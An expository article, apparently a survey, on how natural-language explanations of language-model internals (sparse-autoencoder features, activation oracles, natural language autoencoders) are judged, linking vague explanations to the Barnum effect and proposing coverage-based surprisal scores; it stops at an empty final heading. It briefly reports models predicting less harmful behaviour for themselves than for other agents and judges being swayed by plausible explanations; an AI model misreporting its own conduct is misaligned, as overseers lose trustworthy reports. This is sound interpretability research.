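# Measuring how informative natural-language explanations of neural network internals are

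## Feature descriptions, activation explanations and how they are judged

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. When they study language models, they increasingly report their results in ordinary English. One language model writes a sentence or a paragraph about what some part of another model represents, and people read that instead of the raw numbers. Language models can easily write millions of these explanations, but it is harder to tell a good one from one that would fit almost any input. Researchers have proposed quite different measures for telling them apart.

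### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector called an activation, usually thousands of numbers long. An activation late in a conversation depends on the tokens before it, so it can carry information about the conversation as a whole as well as the token at that position.

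*Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, a survey of the field by Feldhus and Kopf (2025), defines a neuron as one of the intermediate dimensions in a layer's feed-forward part, and counts it as active when its value is positive. A single neuron is often active on unrelated inputs, so its value rarely has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts become overlapping directions in activation space. "Feature" is the general word for what is being described, which can be a neuron or a learned direction in activation space that responds to some inputs and not to others.

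To find such directions, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rebuilds activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's mid-sized model. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, none of them negative. The decoder has one fixed direction $d_i$ for each feature and adds these up, weighted by the strengths:

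$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector. Training brings $\hat{x}$ closer to $x$ and penalizes large strengths, which makes most of them zero. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge and on photographs of it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the training rewards only a good copy of the activation. Names such as "Golden Gate Bridge" are added afterwards by a person or a model who looks at the inputs on which each direction is active.

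### Describing a feature

A feature description is text that specifies which inputs activate a feature, such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge". It is a claim about many inputs, including all those on which the feature should be inactive.

The standard way to describe a feature is to collect passages that activate it and have a language model summarize what they share. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, recorded feature activity over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 passages of 32 tokens, marking the tokens on which the feature was active and listing how strongly. The model wrote a short phrase describing the feature, such as one about American football positions, particularly the tight end. A second model then scored the phrase by using it to predict where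 the feature would be active. Writing the descriptions cost about $200 per million features.

The description depends a good deal on which 40 passages the model sees. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages with the strongest activations, the descriptions were often concise and specific but didn't cover the feature's weaker activations. Sampling from the whole range of strengths covered these better, but sometimes produced a description too broad to mean much.

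In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) list over-broad and poorly discriminating descriptions among the known faults of describing features from their top-activating passages, and they tried to write descriptions without those passages. They inserted a feature's decoder direction into a language model's activations and fine-tuned the later layers to write a description from it. A judge found that their best-performing model's descriptions agreed with existing ones for about half of a broad sample of unseen features, and for 80% of a smaller set chosen by stricter standards. But the existing descriptions, which were also the training targets, had themselves been written from top-activating passages. Meng and colleagues filtered them for specificity, among other things, and say that agreement with them does not establish correctness.

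### Explaining a single activation

An activation explanation is a text describing what the activation vector from one layer represents at one token of one conversation. It does not cover any other input.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, get such texts by asking. An activation oracle is a language model that they fine-tuned to answer questions about activations. Its prompt contains the number of the layer, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" After the oracle's second layer, the activation $v$ goes into the oracle's own vector $h$ at the placeholder, rescaled to match its length:

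$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

From there the oracle computes as usual and writes an answer. The roughly one million training examples were questions about a model's standing instructions, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activation. Oracles can recover information that is not in the text. Given activations from models trained to hint at a secret word without ever using it, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

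Anthropic points out in its own account of the method that an oracle's answer could reflect the oracle's understanding rather than the target model's. For example, the target model may have picked up several cues about a user without ever combining them to conclude that the user is Irish. An oracle with practice at guessing demographics could draw that conclusion itself from the same cues.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models that explains an activation without being given a question about it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built both from copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from those paragraphs. They trained the pair to bring the rebuilt vector close to the original.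 In one of their cases, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit several times. It also contained supposed quotations from the poem that appear nowhere in the prompt. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since extended the method to several layers and token positions at once, with fewer false claims.

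### Checking a text for accuracy

The obvious way to grade any of these texts is to have a person or a language model compare it with the source text and rate its accuracy.

Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well feature descriptions matched the activating text on a four-point scale. A 0 meant the description was unrelated to the text, a 1 that it was only vaguely related or related to something further away, and a 3 that it cleanly identified the text. Human raters do a similar job in other work. According to Feldhus and Kopf, they are most often shown high-activating examples and asked whether the description is a correct and plausible summary.

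An activation explanation can run to several paragraphs, so judges usually split it into separate claims first. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims from each NLA explanation and compare each with the text. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also sorted claims into supported, contradicted and unsupported, and required the judge to quote evidence for either of the first two verdicts. On the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, 76% to 93% of claims failed the check.

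The check catches invented names and quotations, but it can also reward vagueness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a passage's theme, such as that it concerns the records of a Korean dynasty, held up more often than specific claims, such as that a particular king appears in it. An explainer would therefore look more accurate if it stuck to themes, and even more accurate if it stuck to platitudes.

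### Four explanations of one activation

Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are about law, and two of those 50 are about renewing a trademark. Somebody takes an activation from one of those two and gets four explanations of it.

| Explanation | Accurate? | Conversations it is true of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "the model is processing text" | yes | all 1,000 |
| "a legal question" | yes | 50 |
| "the user asks how to renew a trademark" | yes | 2 |
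| "the user asks how to renew a copyright" | no | not this one |

A judge who rates only accuracy would correctly reject the copyright explanation but would have to give the other three the same mark, because they are all accurate. Yet a reader who wanted to know what the conversation was about would learn nothing from the first and nearly everything from the third.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026), the source of the example that swaps trademark for copyright, treats truth as a relation between activations and explanations. Each activation has a set of true explanations, and anything that follows from a true explanation is also in the set. If the model is processing a question about renewing a trademark, it is also processing a legal question, and it is also processing text. The set therefore always includes the least informative explanations alongside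 the specific ones. If a scoring method gives every true explanation the same score, an uninformative explanation can get the top score. For example, an explainer that produced "the model is processing text" for all 1,000 activations would have perfect accuracy, while one that named the topic of each conversation and got one in ten wrong would score lower.

A graded scale helps somewhat. On a scale like that of Templeton and colleagues, a judge could well refuse the top mark to "the model is processing text" because it does not cleanly identify anything. But the judge is then penalizing something other than inaccuracy, and must decide by taste how large the penalty should be. The scale gives no rule for how much better "renew a trademark" is than "a legal question".

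The same words can be false as a feature description. Suppose a feature is active on the two trademark conversations and on no others. The description "legal questions" is then wrong about 48 conversations, and "text" is wrong about 998. Vagueness makes these descriptions wrong, and a test could expose the error. A judge who looks only at the two conversations that activate the feature will miss it, because both are legal questions and both are text. As an activation explanation, "a legal question" has no such error because it is true of the activation. Comparing it with other inputs can only show how little it narrows down the possibilities.

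Generic explanations are common. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) ran 77 queries on activation oracles across 33 stretches of model reasoning, on subjects from geometry to logic puzzles. Claude Opus, as the judge, classed 49.4% of the answers as vague or generic. Many of these were roughly right about the problem but didn't help identify what the model was stuck on. Partly for this reason, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the training data in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, and their oracle became more specific. Its measured hallucinations also got worse at first, which they attribute to the greater specificity, since a judge can't mark a sufficiently vague statement as false. They also warn that a model judge recognizes vagueness reliably only with careful prompts and manual spot-checks.

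### Informativeness, truth, causal relevance and readability

Informativeness, the quality that separates the three accurate explanations, is how far a text narrows down which input it is about.

A narrow explanation can still be false. The copyright explanation is about as narrow as the trademark one, but it is wrong. Even a single explanation can contain false claims and still narrow down the passage it came from. Claims made by the released NLAs often failed the source check, yet a judge in Lek and colleagues' study used explanations from the same NLAs to pick the passage's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A judge who sees the conversation checks whether an explanation is true of the conversation, not of the activation, and Denamganaï distinguishes the two. An activation may not encode every detail of its input, and the conversation cannot settle some claims,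 such as that a hint in the prompt caused the model's answer.

A description is causally relevant if the thing it describes affects what the model goes on to do. Šekrst and Geld argue that a text can identify an activation without being causally relevant. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that made the model produce words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of the inputs that activated it.

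Readability is whether a person can follow the text, and it can fall while informativeness rises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw that during NLA training, the explanations became more useful for predicting facts about the input and the model's behaviour, but the writing got steadily worse.

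## Why evaluators accept descriptions that fit everything

Psychologists found this problem in personality testing long before anyone tried to describe neural network internals. People tend to accept a vague personality sketch as an accurate description of themselves in particular, even when it would fit almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, or the Forer effect after the psychologist whose classroom experiment began the research on it.

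### Forer's experiment

Psychologists sometimes checked a personality test by asking clients whether the results were right. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, argued that a client's agreement is not evidence for the test if the results are true of everyone. Having two eyes, for example, does not distinguish one vertebrate from another, because all vertebrates have two eyes. Forer had recently met a night-club graphologist, who read character from handwriting and cited clients' agreement as proof that the readings were accurate. Forer suggested that a psychologist could get the same agreement blindfolded.

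To demonstrate this, Forer had 39 introductory psychology students fill in a questionnaire about the hobbies, reading, job and secret hopes of their ideal person. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. All the sketches contained the same 13 statements, most of them from a newsstand astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life". Forer used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so that nobody would see a neighbour's sketch.

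The students rated, from 0 to 5, how well the questionnaire revealed personality and how well the sketch revealed their own basic characteristics. They then marked each statement as true, false or uncertain. Of the 39 students, 34 gave the sketch a 4 or a 5, and the average was about 4.3. Only one student rated the questionnaire below 4. Afterwards Forer read the first statement aloud and asked who had a similar one in their sketch. Every student raised a hand, and the class burst out laughing.

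Students who marked more statements as true tended to rate the sketch higher, but their ratings of the questionnaire had no significant relation to how many statements they marked as true. The most critical student accepted only five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the questionnaire a 4. Once a sketch seemed roughly right, the students also approved of the method that had supposedly produced it.

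Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than ratings of individual statements, so it is sensible for researchers to split an activation explanation into separate claims before checking it. But this would not have helped much in Forer's study, because the students accepted an average of 10.2 out of 13 statements even when judging them one at a time.

### True of nearly everyone

Meehl (1956), in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*, proposed the name "Barnum effect" because a colleague, Donald Paterson, had been comparing many psychological reports to the work of the circus owner P. T. Barnum. Meehl applied the name to descriptions that fit a patient "largely or wholly by virtue of their triviality". The definition concerns base rates, meaning how common a trait is in the population the psychologist sees, and does not require anybody to be gullible. Meehl's examples include telling colleagues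 that a known psychiatric patient has some trouble relating emotionally to others.

Meehl also worked out when a test does worse than no test. Suppose a share $P$ of patients have some trait, and $P$ is more than half. A clinician who ignores the test and attributes the trait to every patient is right with probability $P$. Another clinician follows a test that misses a share $q_1$ of the patients with the trait and correctly clears a share $q_2$ of those without it. This clinician is right with probability $P(1-q_1) + (1-P)q_2$, which is higher only if

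$$P < \frac{q_2}{q_1 + q_2}$$

A test that correctly classifies 85% of patients with a trait and 85% of those without it is less accurate than telling everyone they have the trait when more than 85% of patients have it. If 90% have it, the test is right 85% of the time, and telling everyone they have it is right 90% of the time. A test can also do worse than a blanket answer when the trait is rare. In Meehl's example, 10% of a clinic's patients are psychotic, and a sign correctly identifies 85% of them but wrongly flags 15% of the others. Using the sign produces more errors than calling nobody psychotic.

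An explainer that outputs "the model is processing text" for every activation is like the clinician who tells everyone the same thing. Even an unbiased judge would accept that description whether or not the explainer had used information from the activation, so the judge's acceptance can't be evidence that it did.

Meehl's definition also covers reports that hide non-trivial and possibly wrong inferences among statements that are safe because of their base rates. This matters for longer explanations. If an activation explanation contained nine platitudes and one invented name, a judge who reported the share of true claims would give it 90%, even though the only claim that could have been informative was false.

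### Written for the reader

Base rates explain only part of the effect in people, who also respond to the belief that a description was written about them. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the studies that followed Forer's. In 1972 Snyder and Larson gave participants the same sketch, but told some that it was specifically for them and others that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate, and because the words were identical, their truth cannot explain the difference. Several later studies found the same, although two found no significant effect.

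Favourable wording also raises acceptance, but this result is harder to interpret because changing a statement from unflattering to flattering can also change how many people it is true of. The tester's prestige usually matters little. In one study, people accepted sketches from inexperienced students about as readily as sketches from a professional psychologist. However, people accept unfavourable sketches more readily from someone of high status. Participants also rated computer printouts and handwritten profiles about equally.

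An algorithm can earn trust with a description vague enough to fit anyone. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* (2021), the experimenters wanted participants to take a fictitious algorithm's recommendations seriously. Participants answered dummy personality questions, then all received the same vague report, presented as the algorithm's analysis. On average, they rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

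The effect weakens when the experimenter asks whether a description is specific to the person, not only whether it is accurate. In a 1977 study by Greene, students rated a generic sketch as accurate but not as a description of their unique personality, because they realized it would fit their classmates just as well. Harris and Greene (1984) compared a generic sketch with each student's real results from a personality inventory and with an inverted version of those results. The students rated the generic sketch as *more* accurate than their real results but less individual, so accuracy ratings alone would have favored the less informative text.

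Experience in the field also helps people tell specific descriptions from generic ones. In a study by Schroeder and Lesyk, first-year psychology students judged a real sketch and a generic one equally informative, while clinical psychology students rated the real one higher.

Dickson and Kelly argue that people accept many of the statements in these sketches because the statements fit and because "they do not have anything else with which to compare them". They reject the view that people who accept the sketches must be gullible.

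*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for showing raters the inputs that most activated a neuron and asking how well a description matched them. This measures only recall, the share of the neuron's activating inputs that the description fits, so a description as broad as "text" scores perfectly. The paper instead measures the correlation between a description and the neuron's activity across all inputs.

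A judge of an activation explanation has no self-image to flatter, so part of the psychological account does not apply. But the judge usually knows that an explainer wrote the text for this particular activation, which resembles telling participants in the personality studies that a description was written for them.

### Vague answers from activation oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda measured how often activation oracles give vague answers, not how often judges accept them. Claude Opus classed 49.4% of the oracles' answers as vague or generic, and many were too vague to be falsifiable. In one case, the model was working through a puzzle about truth-tellers and liars by considering particular statements made by A, B and C. The oracle's answer suggested that it had the gist of the puzzle, but was too vague to show how much it had picked up about what the model was unsure of.

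Claude Opus could flag such answers because its task was to look for vagueness. That makes it more like Greene's students, who had to say whether the sketch was unique to them, than like Forer's. If it had been asked only whether the answers were accurate, it might have passed many of them.

Bauer and colleagues traced much of the vagueness to LatentQA, the question-and-answer dataset on which the original oracles learned to converse. There, the target model processes a complicated prompt and the oracle has to answer a specific question about it. Bauer and colleagues think the answer is often hard to retrieve from the activations. The oracle then has to guess, and training presumably penalizes a safe general answer less than a wrong specific one.

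In Bauer and colleagues' replacement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a stretch of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations for that part. Bauer and colleagues also gave the oracle activations from five adjacent layers instead of one, replaced web text in the training data with text written by the target model, and added the activations to the oracle's own vectors at greater strength.

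They measured the results with AObench, a suite of 11 tests that they released with the new oracles. In one test, a judge assesses whether the oracle's account of the model's reasoning is concrete, specific to the problem and falsifiable. Another test uses activations from the same tokens in different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ meaningfully, so an oracle that always gave the same generic answer would fail. In other tests, the oracle has to, for example, name a secret word or predict whether the model is about to revise its reasoning.

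On a scale adjusted for chance, the oracles' specificity score rose from 0.076 with the original training recipe to 0.205 with the full new recipe. They became less vague, but they started barely above chance and their specificity is still low. The overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. Replacing LatentQA made the largest single difference, raising the overall score to 0.310 by itself.

Bauer and colleagues also tried to train the oracle directly to give less vague answers. When they trained it on preferences between answers, it often collapsed into a narrow set of outputs. They then tried reinforcement learning with a list of criteria, including whether an answer was specific and falsifiable, and whether it changed when the oracle received activations from a meaningfully different context. The last criterion resembles the shuffled control. Some test scores went up and others went down.

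They blame the judge for much of this. Even with explicit criteria, they found it hard to get a language model to label oracle answers correctly as good or bad. This is the closest to direct evidence that judges of activation explanations have trouble with generic text. But they report practical experience without an error rate, and their report also covers faults other than vagueness.

### Self-reports, placebos and empty explanations

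Several other experiments on AI-written explanations bear on the question only by analogy, because their explanations do not concern activations or features.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied what language models say about their own behaviour. They measured how often 12 models behaved in certain ways under different conditions, such as how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user pushed back. They then asked each model to predict its own rates, and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measured rates, averaged over nine sets of tests. They also asked each model the same questions about "capable AI agents in general".

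| What the model saw | Predicting from answers about itself | Predicting from answers about AI agents in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test questions | +0.24 | +0.28 |

The gap in the bottom row is within the margin of error. A model that had seen the questions predicted other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, with a correlation of +0.25 for other models and +0.27 for itself. Without these comparisons, a reader might have taken the +0.24 as evidence of self-knowledge. The one consistent effect of the first person was that models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for agents in general.

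Some tests left little self-knowledge to find. On a test of which subjects a model finds difficult, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model, because the models largely found the same subjects hard. On some tests of agents following policies, the figure was about 97%, so failure there is stronger evidence of limited self-knowledge. Like Forer's sketch, the self-reports were worded as descriptions of an individual but mostly described a whole population. However, Blandfort and Pawar checked the reports against measured behaviour, so their experiment does not show whether a judge would have accepted them.

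*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) looked at how explanations affect the judge. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a language model wrote an explanation of each forecast. Two models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then judged which of four ranges the size of each forecast's error fell into and rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. They always saw the numerical data, with either no explanation, the real one, or, as a placebo, an explanation of the forecast for a different week.

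| Explanation shown | Correct judgments | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Placebo | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation significantly improved the judgments. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised the judges' confidence. The evidence for this is weak. The real explanations raised confidence significantly, but the placebo raised it by only 0.09 points, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance (p = .051). Failing to find a difference between real and placebo explanations also does not show that they had the same effect. And the placebo made specific claims about the wrong week, so it was not a generic text.

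Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, showed 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. They varied the explanation that came with each answer and kept the image and answer the same. Some explanations argued plausibly for the answer. Others were mismatched, taken from a different question in the same subject area. They also tested a generic text, a "vacuous" explanation that had the form of an explanation but contained no information about the item.

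A judge may accept more answers because it has become less strict, or because it has become better at recognizing correct ones. Cai and colleagues separated these with signal detection theory. If $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and $R_c$ the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

$$c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(R_w) + z(R_c)], \qquad d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c)$$

where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A lower $c$ means the judge is readier to accept any answer. A higher $d'$ means it is better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

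| Text shown with the answer | Average change in $c$ |
| --- | --- |
| Plausible justification | −0.39 |
| Plausible reasoning trace | −0.45 |
| Vacuous explanation | +0.08 |
| Explanation from another question | +0.95 |

The plausible explanations made most judges less strict, without clearly changing $d'$. On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, but only 29.7% when they saw a plausible one. With a plausible explanation, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers that they had called "definitely incorrect" without one. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not follow the general pattern.

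The vacuous text had a small effect in the opposite direction, towards rejection. This is evidence against the idea that anything resembling an explanation makes AI judges more accepting. The result for mismatched text also looks very different from the result for Lukassen and colleagues' placebo, which if anything raised confidence. The difference between the tasks may explain this. Cai's judges had to decide whether to accept an answer, and an argument about a different question obviously failed to support it. Lukassen's judges rated confidence in their own estimates, and an explanation of another week's electricity use may not have looked obviously wrong.

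The judges did not have to grade the explanation itself in either experiment. A vacuous explanation gives a judge no reason to believe an answer about an image, but vacuousness helps when the judge must say whether the explanation is accurate, because the explanation contains nothing that could be wrong. Cai's results are therefore compatible with the base-rate problem, which would exist even if generic text were not persuasive at all. They also suggest a separate problem with specific explanations. A judge might wrongly accept a plausible account of the wrong thing, such as "the user asks how to renew a copyright".

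### A missing experiment

In a direct equivalent of Forer's experiment, judges would rate the same generic text as a description of many different activations or features. A literature search found no such experiment, though someone may have run one.

The personality studies suggest a way to separate the two causes. The experimenter could tell some judges that the explainer wrote the text for this activation, and tell others that it wrote the same text for activations in general. Any difference between their ratings would come from the label. Each judge could also rate separately whether the text is true and whether it would fit other activations equally well. Judges could correctly give "the model is processing text" top marks for truth every time, but they would be wrong to also rate it as specific to each activation.

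## Specificity: how few inputs a description is true of

An evaluator can test how specific a text is by counting how many inputs in a large set it is true of, without asking judges whether it would fit other activations equally well. Denamganaï turns this count into a measure of how informative an activation explanation is.

### Coverage and surprisal

Let $E(c)$ be the set of activations of which an explanation $c$ is true, and let $\mathcal{D}$ be the distribution that the activations come from. The coverage of the explanation is the probability that a random activation $h$ from $\mathcal{D}$ belongs to that set:

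$$\mu(c) = \Pr_{h\sim\mathcal{D}}[h \in E(c)]$$

Its surprisal is minus the logarithm of its coverage. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

$$I(c) = -\log_2 \mu(c)$$

The logarithm comes from the mathematical theory of communication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* illustrates it with Edgar Allan Poe's raven, which answers "nevermore" to every question. The answer is certain in advance, so hearing it conveys 0 bits. The result of one fair coin toss conveys 1 bit. Two tosses have four equally likely outcomes, and each bit halves the remaining possibilities, so their results convey 2 bits.

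For the 1,000 conversations, with each one equally likely, the three true explanations get these scores:

| Explanation | Conversations it is true of | Coverage | Surprisal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the model is processing text" | 1,000 | 1 | 0 bits |
| "a legal question" | 50 | 0.05 | 4.3 bits |
| "the user asks how to renew a trademark" | 2 | 0.002 | 9.0 bits |

Surprisal can rank these explanations, but truth alone cannot, because anything that follows from a true explanation is also true. If $c$ entails $c'$, then every activation in $E(c)$ is also in $E(c')$, so $\mu(c) \le \mu(c')$ and $I(c) \ge I(c')$. An explanation therefore scores at least as high as anything it entails. Denamganaï accordingly describes the verbalizer's task as finding the most informative explanation that is true of the activation.

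Taken literally, this measure favours any detail that is unique to one input. If the user's message is the only one of the 1,000 with exactly 212 characters, then "the message has 212 characters" scores 10.0 bits, one more than the trademark explanation. A verbatim copy of the conversation would score the same. Surprisal measures how far a text narrows down the input, even when the details that do so are uninteresting.

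A feature description can be too specific as well as too broad, so lower coverage isn't always better. In an example from *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), "black cat" is too specific for a neuron that is active on all cats.

### Estimating coverage

An evaluator has to estimate coverage from the inputs, because nobody can look at an activation and see which English sentences are true of it. The evaluator draws $N$ inputs at random, shows each one to a judge with the explanation, and asks whether the explanation is true of that input. If the judge says yes $k$ times, the estimated coverage is $k/N$.

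This works well for broad explanations but badly for narrow ones. Suppose the 1,000 conversations are a random sample from a service that handles millions. The 95% confidence interval for the surprisal of "a legal question", which has 50 matches, is about 3.9 to 4.7 bits. For the trademark explanation, which has two matches, it is 7.1 to 12.0 bits. With no matches, the formula gives infinity, and the evaluator can conclude only that the surprisal is probably above 8.4 bits. Denamganaï gives an alternative for finite samples, $1/(1+|E(c)|)$, where $|E(c)|$ is the number of matches. It stays finite when there are no matches, but unlike the logarithm, it doesn't add up across independent claims.

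Mistakes by the judge also affect the scores of narrow explanations the most. If the judge wrongly said yes to 1% of the conversations that don't match, it would count about 12 conversations as trademark renewals instead of two, and the score would fall from 9.0 to 6.4 bits. The same error rate would raise the count of legal conversations from 50 to about 60, lowering the score by only a quarter of a bit.

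The score also depends on where the inputs come from. For a law firm's chatbot, "a legal question" is true of nearly every conversation, so it scores close to 0 bits. At a trademark office's help desk, where perhaps one conversation in four is about a renewal, the trademark explanation would score 2 bits.

A description's surprisal means little unless the evaluator also states the distribution of inputs. About 5% of the text Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to train the Claude NLAs came from post-training transcripts of earlier Claude models, and the rest resembled pretraining data. If "this is a conversation with an AI assistant" is true only of those transcripts, it scores 4.3 bits on that mixture. For the open models, they gave chat data half the total weight during reinforcement learning, which would lower the same statement's score to 1 bit.

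Bauer and colleagues have a judge rate specificity instead of counting the inputs a description is true of. One rating takes much less work than a thousand comparisons. But the rating has no unit, and the judge has no defined set of other inputs to compare against.

### Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory

The measure is much older than language models. In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952) wanted to measure the information in a sentence's meaning, which communication theorists deliberately leave aside. Their running example is a census that records only whether each of three people is male or female and young or old, which gives 64 possible results. They define a sentence's content as the set of results it rules out. "The first person is male and young, and the second is female and young" leaves four possible results, so it rules out the other 60.

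They then propose two ways to measure the amount of content. If $m(c)$ is the logical probability of a sentence, meaning its probability before any evidence comes in, the two measures are

$$\text{cont}(c) = 1 - m(c), \qquad \text{inf}(c) = -\log_2 m(c)$$

The first measure gives odd results for a series of independent yes/no facts. The first fact adds 1/2, the second 1/4 and the third 1/8, even though none of them makes the others more likely. With the second measure, each fact adds 1 bit. Denamganaï's surprisal has the same form as the second measure but replaces logical probability with a frequency among activations. "The model is processing text" therefore scores 0 bits because every input in the distribution is text, even though logic doesn't guarantee this.

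Surprisals add only if the claims are independent, meaning that the probability of both being true is the product of their separate probabilities. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 conversations are in Spanish and five of those are about law. Then "a legal question" scores 4.3 bits, "in Spanish" scores 3.3, and the two together score 7.6. But "a legal question" and "the user asks how to renew a trademark" together score 9.0 bits, not 13.3, because the second claim implies the first. If an evaluator added the separate scores, an explainer could raise its total by including redundant claims.

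Adding can also give too low a total. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe two sentences that are each true in 32 of 64 equally likely cases, so each carries 1 bit. Only one case makes both of them true, so together they carry 6 bits. An evaluator can avoid both errors by scoring each claim for what it adds to the claims before it:

$$\text{inf}(j \mid i) = \text{inf}(i \text{ and } j) - \text{inf}(i)$$

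For a reader who already knows that the conversation is about law, the trademark explanation adds 4.6 bits.

### Surprising wording

Researchers also use "surprisal" for the improbability of a text's words under a language model, which is a different quantity. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) estimates the information in a caption by adding up the surprisal of each word $w_t$ under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model:

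$$-\sum_t \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

The reasoning is that specific captions take more bits to encode than generic or templated ones, which are more predictable. According to the paper, this is a proxy, because no metric directly measures how much meaning free text contains.

The proxy also rewards odd phrasing. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) explains that low surprisal marks wording a model treats as natural or expected. "Textual matter undergoes processing within the model" would probably score higher than "the model is processing text", although both are true of every input. Misspellings and padding would also raise the total surprisal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the extreme example of a monkey pressing typewriter keys at random, which produces a lot of information by the standards of communication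 theory. The writing in NLA explanations gets worse during training, so their surprisal could rise without the explanations becoming more specific.

Denamganaï distinguishes how much a text's wording changes from how much its truth changes. Replacing "trademark" with "copyright" makes the explanation false by changing one word, but a paraphrase can change nearly every word and leave the explanation true of exactly the same activations, so its coverage stays the same.

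### Contradictions and false explanations

Coverage also has a serious flaw as a basis for scoring, because an explanation's surprisal does not depend on whether the explanation is true of the activation. Carnap and Bar-Hillel knew and accepted that their measure has this property. A contradiction rules out every possible case, so its logical probability is 0 and its information is infinite. They call a contradiction "too informative to be true" and say that information in their sense does not imply truth. Floridi's *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information* (2004) named this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox.

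NLAs sometimes contradict themselves. Lek and colleagues give the example of a passage about someone with the stage name Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation gave the person's real name as Kristopher Ellis and then as Tracy Ellzell. A judge who took this literally would find the explanation true of no input, so it would get the highest possible score for specificity.

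A false explanation can score high on specificity without contradicting itself. If two of the 1,000 conversations are about renewing a copyright, the false copyright explanation scores 9.0 bits, the same as the true trademark one. If none of them is, it scores higher.

Floridi lists earlier proposals for handling contradictions: giving them all the same infinite value, excluding them in advance, or giving them a value of zero. None of these applies to the copyright explanation, which is false but not contradictory. Floridi's own measure does, because it takes truth into account. For a true statement, it computes a degree of vacuity, the share of possible situations that the statement fits. For a false one, it computes a degree of inaccuracy, the share of the statement's elementary claims that are wrong. The statement's informativeness is $1-\vartheta^2$, where $\vartheta$ is whichever degree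 applies.

Floridi's measure can score a slightly inaccurate statement above a vague true one. If nine people are in a library, "there are ten people in the library" is false, but it may be more useful than "there is someone in the library". However, the measure gives nearly the same score to the true explanations in the trademark example. "A legal question" would score 0.9975 and the trademark explanation 0.999996. The copyright explanation would score 0.89 if one of its three elementary claims were wrong.

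### Making truth count

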